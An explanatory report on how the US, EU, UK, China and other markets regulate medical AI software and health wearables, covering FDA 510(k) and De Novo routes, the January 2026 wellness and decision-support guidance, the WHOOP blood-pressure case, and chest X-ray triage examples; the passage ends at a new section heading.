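# Global and national regulation of medical AI and connected health devices

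## What medical AI regulation covers and who enforces it

Under medical AI regulation, public authorities decide whether and on what terms a company may sell software that helps diagnose, treat or monitor patients. This regulation grew out of medical device law, which once covered only objects such as pacemakers and X-ray machines and now also covers programs that run on a hospital's servers. Each country has its own system, except that European Union members share one, and permission to sell applies only within the system that granted it.

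Annalise Enterprise, a program from a Sydney company, connects to a hospital's X-ray archive and checks each new chest X-ray study for a few urgent findings, such as a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung). It uses a neural network that the company trained on more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies. If the program detects an urgent finding, it moves the study up the radiologist's queue, but it never moves a study down. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for the US market, gave the program 510(k) clearance, the permission for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The company had tested the program on 3,252 cases from four US hospital sites. At a middle setting, it detected 95.0% of the pneumothoraxes and correctly did not flag 94.1% of the studies without one, according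 to the summary attached to the clearance letter from the FDA (2025).

The US clearance covers five findings in patients aged 22 or older, and only for sorting the queue. The company may not sell the program in the US as a tool that points to a spot on the image or rules out a disease. Its permission in Europe is much broader. The company's announcement, *Annalise CXR is CE marked for use in the UK and Europe*, describes a tool that detects 124 findings and highlights them for the radiologist. A British register entry, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Annalise Enterprise CXR*, lists the tool for patients aged 16 and above. AuntMinnie reported in *Lungscreen Australia adopts Annalise.ai software* that radiologists at the Australian lung-screening provider also have the version with up to 124 findings.

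A company chooses which findings to apply for, and each needs its own evidence, so the gap between 5 and 124 is not a count of American refusals. Annalise.ai started in the US with pneumothorax alone in February 2022 and added the other four findings later, according to *annalise.ai Announces FDA 510(k) Clearance for Additional CXR Findings*. Its European permission did not give it the right to sell any of them in the US.

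### What the terms mean

A *medical device* is a product, including software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, monitoring or preventing disease. The wording varies by law, but the US and EU definitions both depend on the maker's intent. The US statute also covers products intended to affect the structure or function of the body, while the EU definition explicitly names software and adds the prediction and prognosis of disease.

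A product's *intended purpose*, or "intended use" in US law, is the use its maker claims for it on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. It largely determines whether device law applies and how strictly. A company that sells a wrist sensor to help runners pace themselves is usually outside device law, but it needs permission to sell the same sensor for detecting an irregular heartbeat. The chest X-ray program analyzes the same images in the US and Europe, but its intended purpose is sorting in the US and help with interpretation in Europe.

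An *AI-enabled device* is a medical device in which a machine-learning model performs some or all of the function. The model may be the whole product, as with Annalise Enterprise, or part of a machine, as in an MRI scanner that uses a neural network to sharpen its images. Definitions vary here too. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese guidelines from 2021 limit the category to software that works on data from medical devices. A program that works only from symptoms a patient types in may therefore fall outside it.

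A *connected health device* is a sensor, wearable, implant or home monitor that sends health data over a network. Only some of these are medical devices. A step counter, for example, normally needs no permission. Apple's feature that warns watch wearers of possible high blood pressure is a medical device, and it has been on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices since the agency cleared it in September 2025.

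That list is the usual source for the number of such products. The FDA updated it on September 4, 2026, according to its device center's news log, *CDRH New* (2026). It then had 1,614 entries, the newest from June 29, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the same total. The agency authorized 331 of them in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to MedTech Dive. Through the end of 2025, radiology accounted for 1,094 of 1,430 devices, or about three quarters, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

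The total is approximate. FDA staff find devices for the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and the agency warns on the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not comprehensive. The list can also overstate the number of products, because each row is an authorization and one product can have more than one. For example, the uMR 680, a Chinese company's MRI scanner, has one row for July 2025 and another for September. A listing also doesn't show that any hospital uses the device.

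### Who decides, and who supervises

In some places, a public agency reviews the maker's evidence and decides whether a device complies, while in others the agency appoints and supervises outside organizations that make the decision. The table covers devices of moderate or high risk. In most of these markets, makers of the simplest products can declare or register compliance themselves.

| Market | Public authority | Who decides before sale |
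|---|---|---|
| United States | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA |
| European Union | A national authority in each member state | A notified body |
| United Kingdom | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | An approved body that the MHRA has designated; Great Britain also accepts the EU's CE mark |
| China | National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) | The NMPA, or a provincial authority for moderate-risk devices from Chinese makers |
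| Japan | Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) | The health ministry, after a PMDA review; private certification bodies for many moderate-risk devices |
| Australia | Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) | The TGA, often relying on a foreign certificate or approval |

The EU has no counterpart to the FDA for devices. The European Medicines Agency approves many drugs but does not authorize devices for sale. A company with an AI tool for chest X-rays hires a *notified body*, an independent organization that a member state has designated for the task; many are testing and certification firms. The notified body audits the company, examines its technical file and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The company itself then puts the *CE mark* on the product to declare that it meets EU law, and may sell it across the EU. Once the product is on sale, national authorities such as France's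 ANSM or Germany's BfArM investigate accidents and can order it off the market. Even specialists confuse these roles. A comparison of five markets by Zhang and colleagues lists "CE" as Europe's regulatory agency, though CE is only the mark.

Companies pay fees to both the FDA and notified bodies, but a company that finds one notified body slow or strict can take its next product to another. In the US, companies have no alternative to the FDA. The agency lets accredited outside reviewers do the first review of some applications, but it still makes the final decision.

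The FDA reserves "approval" for its most demanding review, and most AI-enabled devices have clearance instead. Newspapers and companies nevertheless write "FDA-approved" for almost anything on the FDA's list. A *breakthrough designation* gives a company closer contact with FDA reviewers while it prepares its application, but it is neither approval nor clearance. In November 2026 the company behind the chest X-ray program, now called Harrison.ai, announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that it had received one for software that drafts radiology reports, and acknowledged that the FDA had not cleared or approved the software.

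### Four kinds of rule

Permission to sell a medical device covers less than buyers tend to assume. In its letter about Annalise Enterprise, the FDA told the company that clearance did not mean the agency had found the product to comply with the rest of device law, or with laws that other federal agencies administer. A hospital that installs the program is subject to at least three other sets of rules, and different people are responsible for each.

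Privacy law governs the use of patient data. In the US, the main statute for health care is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), whose privacy and security rules protect health information held by health care providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors. HIPAA does not require products to be approved or tested by the government before sale. The Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department enforces it, mostly by investigating complaints and breaches. Some vendors advertise devices as "HIPAA-certified", but these certifications come from private companies and the government does not recognize them. Complying with HIPAA is also separate from having permission to market a medical device. A hospital can violate HIPAA while using an FDA-cleared device if it sends X-rays to a contractor without the required agreement, and a symptom-checking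 app with excellent privacy practices may still lack permission to diagnose anyone. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) plays a similar role and applies to almost everyone who handles personal data.

Device cybersecurity law requires makers to secure their products, while the security part of HIPAA requires hospitals and their contractors to protect patient information. An intruder who copies chest X-rays breaches patients' privacy, but one who switches off the alerts for collapsed lungs endangers patients even if no data leaves the building. Under a 2022 law, US makers of a "cyber device", broadly one with software that can connect to the internet and could be open to attack, must show the FDA how they will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress,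 says many AI-enabled devices will probably meet that definition. Cybersecurity rules therefore overlap with the rules on permission to sell, because a maker that leaves out this plan will not get clearance.

Separate rules govern how clinicians may use a tool. The FDA cleared the chest X-ray program for trained clinicians qualified to read such images, and not as the sole basis for a decision. That limits what the company may claim, but federal law leaves practitioners free to use a legally marketed device for purposes outside its label. For example, the company could not promote the program as a way to skip the human reading of every X-ray on which it found nothing. Whether a hospital could use it that way would depend on state law, medical licensing boards, the insurers who pay for radiologists' readings, and ultimately malpractice courts. In the EU, member states likewise organize their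 own health care, so a CE mark gives a company access to the whole EU market but does not determine how doctors in each country may work.

### A law for products that stay the same

Medical device law developed around physical devices. A 1938 statute let the FDA act against dangerous or falsely labeled devices, but in most cases only after they were on sale. Congress added review before sale in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, had injured thousands of women. FDA clearance letters, including the one for Annalise Enterprise, still contain the date the amendments became law, May 28, 1976, because 510(k) clearance began as a comparison with devices that were on the market before that day.

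European governments wrote common rules in the 1990s and tightened them after a scandal that involved the same assumption that a product stays fixed. A French company, PIP, had obtained its CE mark for breast implants with medical-grade silicone, then filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel that the certificate did not cover. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), in force for new devices since May 2021, brought stricter oversight and covers much more software than the old rules did. The chest X-ray tool is now certified under the MDR, as its maker reported in *Annalise Enterprise CXR granted CE Mark under MDR class IIb*.

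Reviewing a product once, before sale, makes sense for a hip implant, because the design stays the same for years and there is time for another review if the maker changes it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to remain largely unchanged in use, and generally asks for a further submission when a change needs review. This approach is harder to apply to software, because a company can send a new version to every customer overnight, and often should if the old one has a security flaw. Machine learning adds to the difficulty. A company that collects new images every month could retrain its model every month, and each retraining may improve results for some patients while worsening them for others.

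Accuracy can also change without any change to the code. The company tested Annalise Enterprise's detection of spinal fractures only on X-rays of upright patients, and the cleared instructions warn that results may differ for patients lying on their backs. If a hospital begins to image more patients in bed, the device's accuracy there may differ from what the FDA reviewed. A review before sale can lead to a warning on the label, but it cannot detect such a change in a particular hospital two years later.

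China and the United States regulate updates to medical AI differently. Zhang and colleagues report that makers of self-learning software in China must lock the algorithm once it is on the market and may release an update only after the NMPA has approved the modification. This keeps the product fixed but slows its improvement. In 2022, the US Congress gave legal backing to the predetermined change control plan, which is approved with the device and lists future changes the maker may make without a new application. Generative models, which produce free text, fit the older approach to device regulation even less well, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

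Some in the industry would prefer regulation to focus on devices after sale rather than before it. An October 2025 petition to the FDA sought a partial exemption from 510(k) review for several kinds of radiology software. The product codes at issue, listed in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, include both codes under which the FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise. The agency refused in April 2026, citing uneven performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In September it published a further notice on exemption for the same kinds of software (listed in the FDA log under September 16).

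## Which wearables and software count as medical devices

A company first has to know whether device law applies to its product. If the law does not apply, the company can sell the product without clearance or a CE mark and does not have to report injuries to a device regulator. If it does apply, the company has duties that grow with the product's risk class. A program that reads chest X-rays is clearly a device, but it is harder to say whether programs that suggest drugs to a doctor or wristbands that estimate blood pressure are devices.

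Wearables and health software can fall outside US device regulation in two ways. First, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about patients. Second, the FDA uses *enforcement discretion*, which means it announces that it will not apply device rules to certain products, even if they are legally devices.

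According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, wellness software unrelated to disease falls outside the definition of a medical device. Physical products with the same purpose rely on the FDA's discretion not to enforce device requirements, as does any product that links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of disease. Makers can sell their products in either case, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion without asking Congress.

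### The four criteria for decision support software

Decision support software is excluded from device law only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E). The table's examples of software that fails these criteria come from the FDA's guidance on the section, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). FDA staff went through many of these examples in March 2026 at the agency's town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

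| Criterion | An example that fails it |
|---|---|
| 1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on blood or other samples), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system | A program that drafts treatment plans for cognitive impairment and analyzes PET scans to do so |
| 2. The maker intends it to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines | A program that proposes a diagnosis for a radiology report from information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources |
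| 3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease | A calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take |
| 4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them | A program that ranks depression treatments without supplying the full reports of the studies it used |

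The insulin calculator also fails the fourth criterion, because the patient has to act quickly.

One program that passes is a tool that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient. It searches a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the basis for the ranking and the warnings from the drugs' labels. The decision is not urgent, so the doctor has time to read this material. The depression program in the table does nearly the same job with the same kind of data, but it is a device only because it leaves out much of this supporting information. Its developer could take it outside device regulation by adding the missing information, without changing the ranking.

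Whether data count as a "pattern" depends largely on the frequency of measurement. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes are a pattern, and software that analyzes them is a device. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings from a hospital record also count as a pattern. The FDA treats a program that predicts heart-failure admissions from daily readings, some of them from wearables, as a device because its output is too specific and supports urgent decisions, not because the readings form a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous samples but does not specify how many readings per day make a pattern.

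Urgency affects whether software counts as a device because automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, grows when people have no time to check it. Software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and alerts a doctor is therefore a device, even if it analyzes no images or raw signals.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued new versions of its guidance on decision support and on general wellness products without first asking for public comment. It reissued the decision support document on January 29 with a minor correction. The statute did not change, and guidance is not binding on companies or the agency. Companies still plan around it because the FDA uses it to indicate which products it intends to pursue.

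The main change for decision support concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, a program was supposed to offer a list of options, and one that named a single drug or calculated a risk score for a disease was a device. The FDA still holds that such software fails the third criterion, but no longer enforces device rules against it if the software meets the other criteria and only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. A program may now estimate a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

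The same program remains a regulated device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have too little time to review the reasoning. FDA staff said at the town hall that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still avoid regulation as a device, but they did not say which. The agency also has not defined "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington pointed out in its analysis of the decision support guidance.

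The new version also slightly reduces how much developers have to explain about their software. They may summarize their general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, and should avoid overloading doctors with information. FDA staff said that software built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations. They did not explain how a developer would show this for a model whose answers even its makers cannot fully trace.

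The FDA's *General Wellness* guidance (2026) now expressly covers wearables that use noninvasive sensors to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose and similar values. To qualify, the maker must intend the readings solely for wellness and may not offer the product as a substitute for an authorized device. The product may not guide medical treatment, and it may show values that resemble clinical ones only if the maker has validated them. It may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is out of range, as long as it does not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold.

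The FDA's general wellness policy excludes any product that pierces the skin. The FDA does not consider a glucose wearable with microneedles low-risk, even if its maker sells it only for learning about food and warns diabetics not to use it. A noninvasive glucose wearable with the same warning can qualify for the policy, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026).

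The FDA is much less demanding about validation. At a separate town hall on wellness products, FDA staff said the policy has no specific validation requirements. A maker can rely on its own tests and does not have to publish them, although the agency may ask for a summary. Someone who buys a wellness wearable therefore has no assurance that anyone outside the company has checked its accuracy.

### Loosening or clarification

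FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the two documents as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Several law firms also saw a change in policy. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) called them a significant shift and noted that, a day later, the FDA withdrew an international guidance on evaluating medical software. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) described a broader interpretation of what counts as low risk.

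In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) expected many more wellness products to reach the market without review. They found it unusual for the FDA to make such large changes without public comment, and asked whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety. They were particularly worried about software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

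Covington, by contrast, read the decision support guidance as helpful clarifications that keep many existing policies, not a fundamental deregulatory shift. For instance, the rule on urgent decisions moved from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect. Software that analyzes medical images is still a device. The guidance also offers nothing new to makers of symptom checkers and health chatbots for patients, and does not address AI directly. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, called both revisions more measured than some had expected. FDA staff likewise said at the wellness town hall that the policy's basic tenets had not changed.

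The agency's earlier treatment of wearables gives this view some support. Gonzalez and Newberger note that Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold watches with unregulated heart-rate monitors, on a legal basis that was "always a little hazy". Smaller and more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products and learned that theirs were medical devices. A written policy removes the disadvantage these companies faced because they asked.

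Covington's reading fits decision support well, since the FDA largely kept its interpretation of the criteria and made an exception for single answers. The reading is harder to apply to blood pressure, where the FDA had taken a firm position only six months earlier against a company that refused to accept it.

### A wristband that estimates blood pressure

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a screenless fitness band. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart-rate variability and blood-flow patterns during sleep, after one calibration with an ordinary cuff. The company trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

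WHOOP launched its blood-pressure feature without FDA permission. After two calls and an exchange of views with the company, the FDA sent its *Warning Letter* (2025) on July 14, 2025. The letter mainly argued that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says about it. The FDA had already cleared other blood-pressure monitors whose labels never mentioned hypertension, and it saw the same intended use in WHOOP's feature.

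The agency also cited the app's green, yellow and orange gauge for displaying the reading, and the website's advertising of "medical-grade health & performance insights". The FDA considered the disclaimers insufficient because some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The FDA added that the feature would fall outside the wellness policy even if it were marketed only for wellness, because estimating blood pressure is not a low-risk function. Someone with hypertension who sees a falsely low number may feel reassured and go untreated. A doctor who then measures a high value might attribute it to nervousness in the clinic. Hypertension often has no symptoms that would alert the patient to the error.

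In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, WHOOP rejected the FDA's position as inconsistent with the Cures Act, which excludes software for a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device. In August 2025 the company said it would not disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Outside lawyers also thought the FDA's position was weak. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that the agency had invented the idea of an inherent association with disease "out of nowhere".

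The January 2026 guidance gives an example much like WHOOP's product. It describes a wrist-worn activity and recovery wearable that shows sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, measured with an optical sensor. The FDA now calls this a low-risk wellness product, provided the blood-pressure values are validated and no claim implies medical use. The agency closed WHOOP's case on June 17, 2026. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), the FDA told the company that it did not intend to enforce device rules for the feature "as modified", citing both the company's changes and the new guidance. The letter does not describe those changes or cover other products or later modifications.

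The FDA's reversal was only partial, because the company had changed its product. But the agency did abandon its broadest argument, that a blood-pressure estimate is inherently medical and never low-risk. A falsely reassuring reading is as dangerous as it was in 2025. The new policy addresses that danger by requiring validation, but it sets no accuracy standard and requires no review before sale.

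In the European Union, the status of such a wristband depends even more directly on its stated purpose. The MDR's definition of a device includes investigating a physiological process among the medical purposes, but the preamble states that software for lifestyle and well-being purposes is not a device. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the earlier directive in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), which concerned a system that recorded the brain's electrical activity. It held that a product that measures how the body works is a device only if the maker intends it for medical use, and it gave sports goods as an example of products that may take such measurements without being devices.

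Under the EU's software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, software can be a device if it does more than store, transmit or search data, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose of its own. A wristband that turns optical signals into a blood-pressure estimate does more than store data, so its status depends on its purpose. It is probably not a device if the maker describes it strictly as a wellness product, but it is one, and needs a CE mark, if the maker offers it for detecting or monitoring hypertension. National authorities make these judgments case by case, so a maker cannot be sure that they will all agree.

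The result in Great Britain is probably similar. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 took their definition from the same directive that the court interpreted in *Brain Products*. In its guidance on software and apps, the MHRA generally treats fitness and well-being monitoring as non-medical, but it warns makers that a disclaimer will not protect them if they make or imply medical claims elsewhere. The FDA's 2025 theory, under which the number alone made the product a device, has no obvious counterpart in either system.

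### How wording moves a product across the line

In the US, the wording of a notification can now determine whether a wristband counts as a medical device, even if the sensor and algorithm stay the same. For example, FDA staff said a wellness product may show a notification that begins "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days" and suggests seeing a doctor if this is unexpected. The company may trigger it at 100 beats per minute, the accepted clinical threshold for tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat), as long as the message contains neither the number nor the name of the condition. The notification may not use colors or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal.

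Gonzalez and Newberger expect such messages to confuse people, who will learn that they should seek medical advice but not why. In a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Karow (2026) criticized similar distinctions in the WHOOP letter. The company had written that "higher" blood pressure might indicate poor sleep. Karow takes "higher" to mean above the wearer's own baseline, but the FDA apparently took it to mean clinically high. Karow also notes that Garmin shows heart-rate zones in green, yellow and red.

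The policy can have the odd result that a product giving more specific information receives less scrutiny. The hypertension alert that the FDA cleared for Apple's watch draws on data from 30-day periods (SamMobile, 2026). It names a disease but does not provide blood-pressure readings, which Samsung's watches do. A wristband that shows an estimated blood pressure every morning and never mentions hypertension needs no clearance.

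### One product, several markets

These differences lead makers to sell the same hardware with different features. WHOOP's electrocardiogram (ECG) and irregular-rhythm alerts depend on regulatory approval in each country, according to the company's *Feature Availability* page. The ECG is available in the US, most of the EU and Great Britain, among other places. WHOOP has not yet released either feature in Jersey, Guernsey or the Isle of Man, which have their own governments. On the same page, which is for customers in India, WHOOP says Blood Pressure Insights is not a medical device, but this is the company's own view and not a regulator's ruling.

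A company in this position has to switch features on and off by region and control how it describes them. Regulators look at app screens, notifications, websites and advertisements as well as the label. A phrase such as "medical-grade" may be accurate for a cleared ECG but still create regulatory problems for the blood-pressure estimate next to it in the same app. Wellness status removes the FDA's device cybersecurity requirements, though privacy rules from other agencies may still apply. A redesign that adds a colored warning, for example, can end that status.

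Blood-pressure monitoring on Samsung's watches reached the US more than five years after it reached South Korea. Samsung has offered the feature in South Korea and other markets since 2020, according to eWeek's *Samsung Galaxy Watch Finally Brings Blood Pressure Tracking to the US* (2026). In April 2020, the company announced that South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety had cleared the app as medical software. The US release began on March 31, 2026, according to *Galaxy Watch blood pressure monitoring reaches the USA after years of waiting* (Matei, 2026).

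eWeek blamed the delay on US health regulators. But the feature did not arrive through an FDA clearance: Samsung told Android Authority (2026) that it is a wellness feature, is not for medical use and so does not need one. The release came 12 weeks after the new guidance, which suggests that the change in policy opened the way, although Samsung may have had commercial reasons for the timing as well.

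In its US announcement, Samsung wrote that the feature is not intended to prevent or diagnose high blood pressure. Samsung also wrote that nearly half of American adults have the condition, and that it can lead to heart disease and stroke if they do not manage it properly. A strict reading of the FDA's guidance would probably rule out this second passage, because a wearable that shows physiological values loses its wellness status if its advertising refers to a specific disease.

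## Risk classes and the evidence required before sale

Once a product counts as a medical device, its risk class largely determines how much evidence the maker must file and who reviews it. Countries do not share a common scale of risk classes. In the United States, Annalise Enterprise is in class II, the middle of three classes, and in the European Union it is in class IIb, the third of four. In China, a program that does the same job would probably be in class III, the highest.

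Regulators also assign risk classes differently. According to Han and Ceross (2026) in *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI*, the EU applies 22 written rules, the US relies heavily on comparison with devices already on the market, and China matches a product's description and purpose to a catalogue entry.

### The United States: finding an earlier device

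All devices in the US are subject to general controls, such as registering the company, reporting injuries and running a quality system. Class II devices must also meet *special controls*, requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device, such as particular tests or warnings. Class III devices generally need *premarket approval*, for which the maker must show with its own evidence, usually including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective.

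A device that was not on the market before the 1976 amendments starts in class III, regardless of its risk, and stays there until the FDA moves it. The agency describes the routes to a lower class in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices* (2026), an order it published in the Federal Register in June. One is 510(k) clearance, for which the maker compares its device with a *predicate*, an earlier device that does not require premarket approval. The new device must have the same intended use, but its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

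If there is no suitable predicate, the maker can file a *De Novo* request, which asks the FDA to create a new device type in class I or II. Other companies can then use the first device of that type as a predicate. Most AI devices don't need this step. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (the benefit-risk study) counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had listed by 2023, of which 668 had 510(k) clearance, 20 had De Novo decisions and three had premarket approval.

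NeurocareAI, a Texas company, took its chest X-ray program CXRDetectAI through 510(k) review. The program checks images for a pneumothorax or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and marks each study "critical" or "routine". The company chose Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which looks for the same two findings, as its predicate. That choice largely determined the program's class, because the FDA had already put radiology triage software in class II. The FDA agreed that the programs were equivalent and cleared CXRDetectAI on July 8, 2026.

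The public summary compares the two programs, including their users, images, output and speed. Neither program points to a spot on the image or removes a study from the queue. Both algorithms are proprietary, so NeurocareAI assumed that they differ and argued that the differences raise no new safety questions.

NeurocareAI then ran its program on 839 stored X-rays from around the US and compared the results with the judgment of three radiologists. The program detected 97.4% of the 190 pneumothoraxes and did not flag 96.8% of the 649 X-rays without one. For pleural effusion, the figures were 96.4% and 93.8%. The company had decided in advance that the lower end of each figure's 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80%.

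These results are good, but no radiologist used the program during the test, so the test did not measure whether patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) would get treatment sooner. Disease was also common in the sample, where about nine in ten pneumothorax flags were correct. In a hospital where one X-ray in 100 shows a pneumothorax, about three in four flags would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity.

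Accuracy also varied between groups of images. For pleural effusion, the program correctly left 97.9% of healthy studies from Samsung machines unflagged, but only 81.0% of those from Fujifilm machines. The figure fell to 74.8% where medical hardware was visible. NeurocareAI attributed the extra false alarms partly to how Fujifilm machines render images and to hardware that can look like disease. It argued that these false alarms matter less because a clinician reads every X-ray. Only 17 studies came from patients recorded as Black, too few to show whether the program works equally well for them.

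NeurocareAI can now market the program for sorting adult chest X-rays by these two findings, and its clearance has no expiry date. The company would need a different kind of clearance for the program to mark the suspicious spot. DeepHealth received one in September 2026 for software that detects and localizes suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The special controls for detection software require evidence that it improves readers' performance. Makers usually provide it by having radiologists read the same images with and without the program.

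### How far back equivalence can lead

A predicate was often cleared by comparison with an older device, which may itself have been cleared the same way. A new AI tool's chain of predicates can therefore run through an ordinary image-processing program to equipment that was on the market before 1976. Each manufacturer has to justify only the differences between its device and the predicate. Small changes in technology or performance can add up along the chain without anyone comparing the newest device with the first.

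The NeurocareAI file shows how weak a single comparison with a predicate can be. Its summary lists a sensitivity for pneumothorax of 97.4% for the program and 88.9% for its predicate, made by Lunit. Those figures come from different sets of X-rays, so they do not establish which program is better. The sensitivity target was also only 80%, so a program could have met it while detecting a smaller share of pneumothoraxes than the predicate.

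Triage software became a device type in 2018, when the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that alerts specialists to suspected strokes on CT scans. Other AI devices have older and less similar predicates. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined all 168 devices that the FDA added to its AI list for 2024 and identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159 that went through 510(k) review.

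Those 155 devices relied on 141 different predicates, of which 50, about a third, were not AI devices. The oldest predicate dated from 2006, though the median had been on the market for only 2.2 years. Almarie and colleagues counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list, which is incomplete, so the true share without AI may be lower. Their age figures also cover only immediate predicates, and a recent predicate may itself rest on a much older device.

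A predicate without AI can still be a reasonable comparison. If an older program and a neural network both measure the size of the heart, a company can test whether their measurements agree. But the neural network may fail in ways the older program did not, for example on images from one manufacturer's machines. Equivalence then depends on whether the FDA asks for tests that would reveal such failures. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that the choice of predicate also determines the special controls and safety information a company must match, and advises companies to consult the agency early if the choice is unclear.

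### What the FDA changed for radiology in 2026

Caption Health filed a De Novo request with the FDA in September 2022 for software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA granted the request in February 2023, after 149 days, although the law allows 120. It added this new type of radiology AI to the federal code in June 2026, more than three years later.

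Such an order sets the rules for later products. Makers of similar software can use the 510(k) route, but they must describe their training data and test on separate data with enough cases from important patient groups. Their labels must explain when the software may fail. According to the Federal Register order, this type of software also includes a predetermined change control plan, so the label must give a version history and explain how users will learn of changes.

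The consultancy Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* lists De Novo decisions for April to June that created AI device types in neurology and burn care, but none in radiology. An FDA order that took effect in April 2026 moved some diagnostic software from class III to class II, but only for skin lesions.

In 1998, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, needed premarket approval. An FDA order in January 2020 put detection software for mammograms, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay in class II (Ridley, *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*). In June 2025 the agency issued a final order reclassifying software that combines detection and diagnosis, seven years after proposing the change (Carey, *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*). The FDA can therefore lower the class of radiology software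 as it gains experience with it, even if the software's purpose stays the same.

In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software, from 510(k) review. Harrison.ai, the company behind Annalise Enterprise, had requested the exemption, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It proposed that makers assess the risk of their devices and plan their own monitoring after sale. The FDA objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate those plans.

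The FDA also reviewed its own records of every clearance under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis over several years, and found that it had put all of the applications on hold. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies had obtained an earlier authorization for similar software. A hold means that the FDA wanted more information, so these findings do not establish that the devices would have harmed patients, but they weaken the argument that a company with one clearance can be trusted to test its next product without review.

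### The European Union: the maker classifies, the notified body checks

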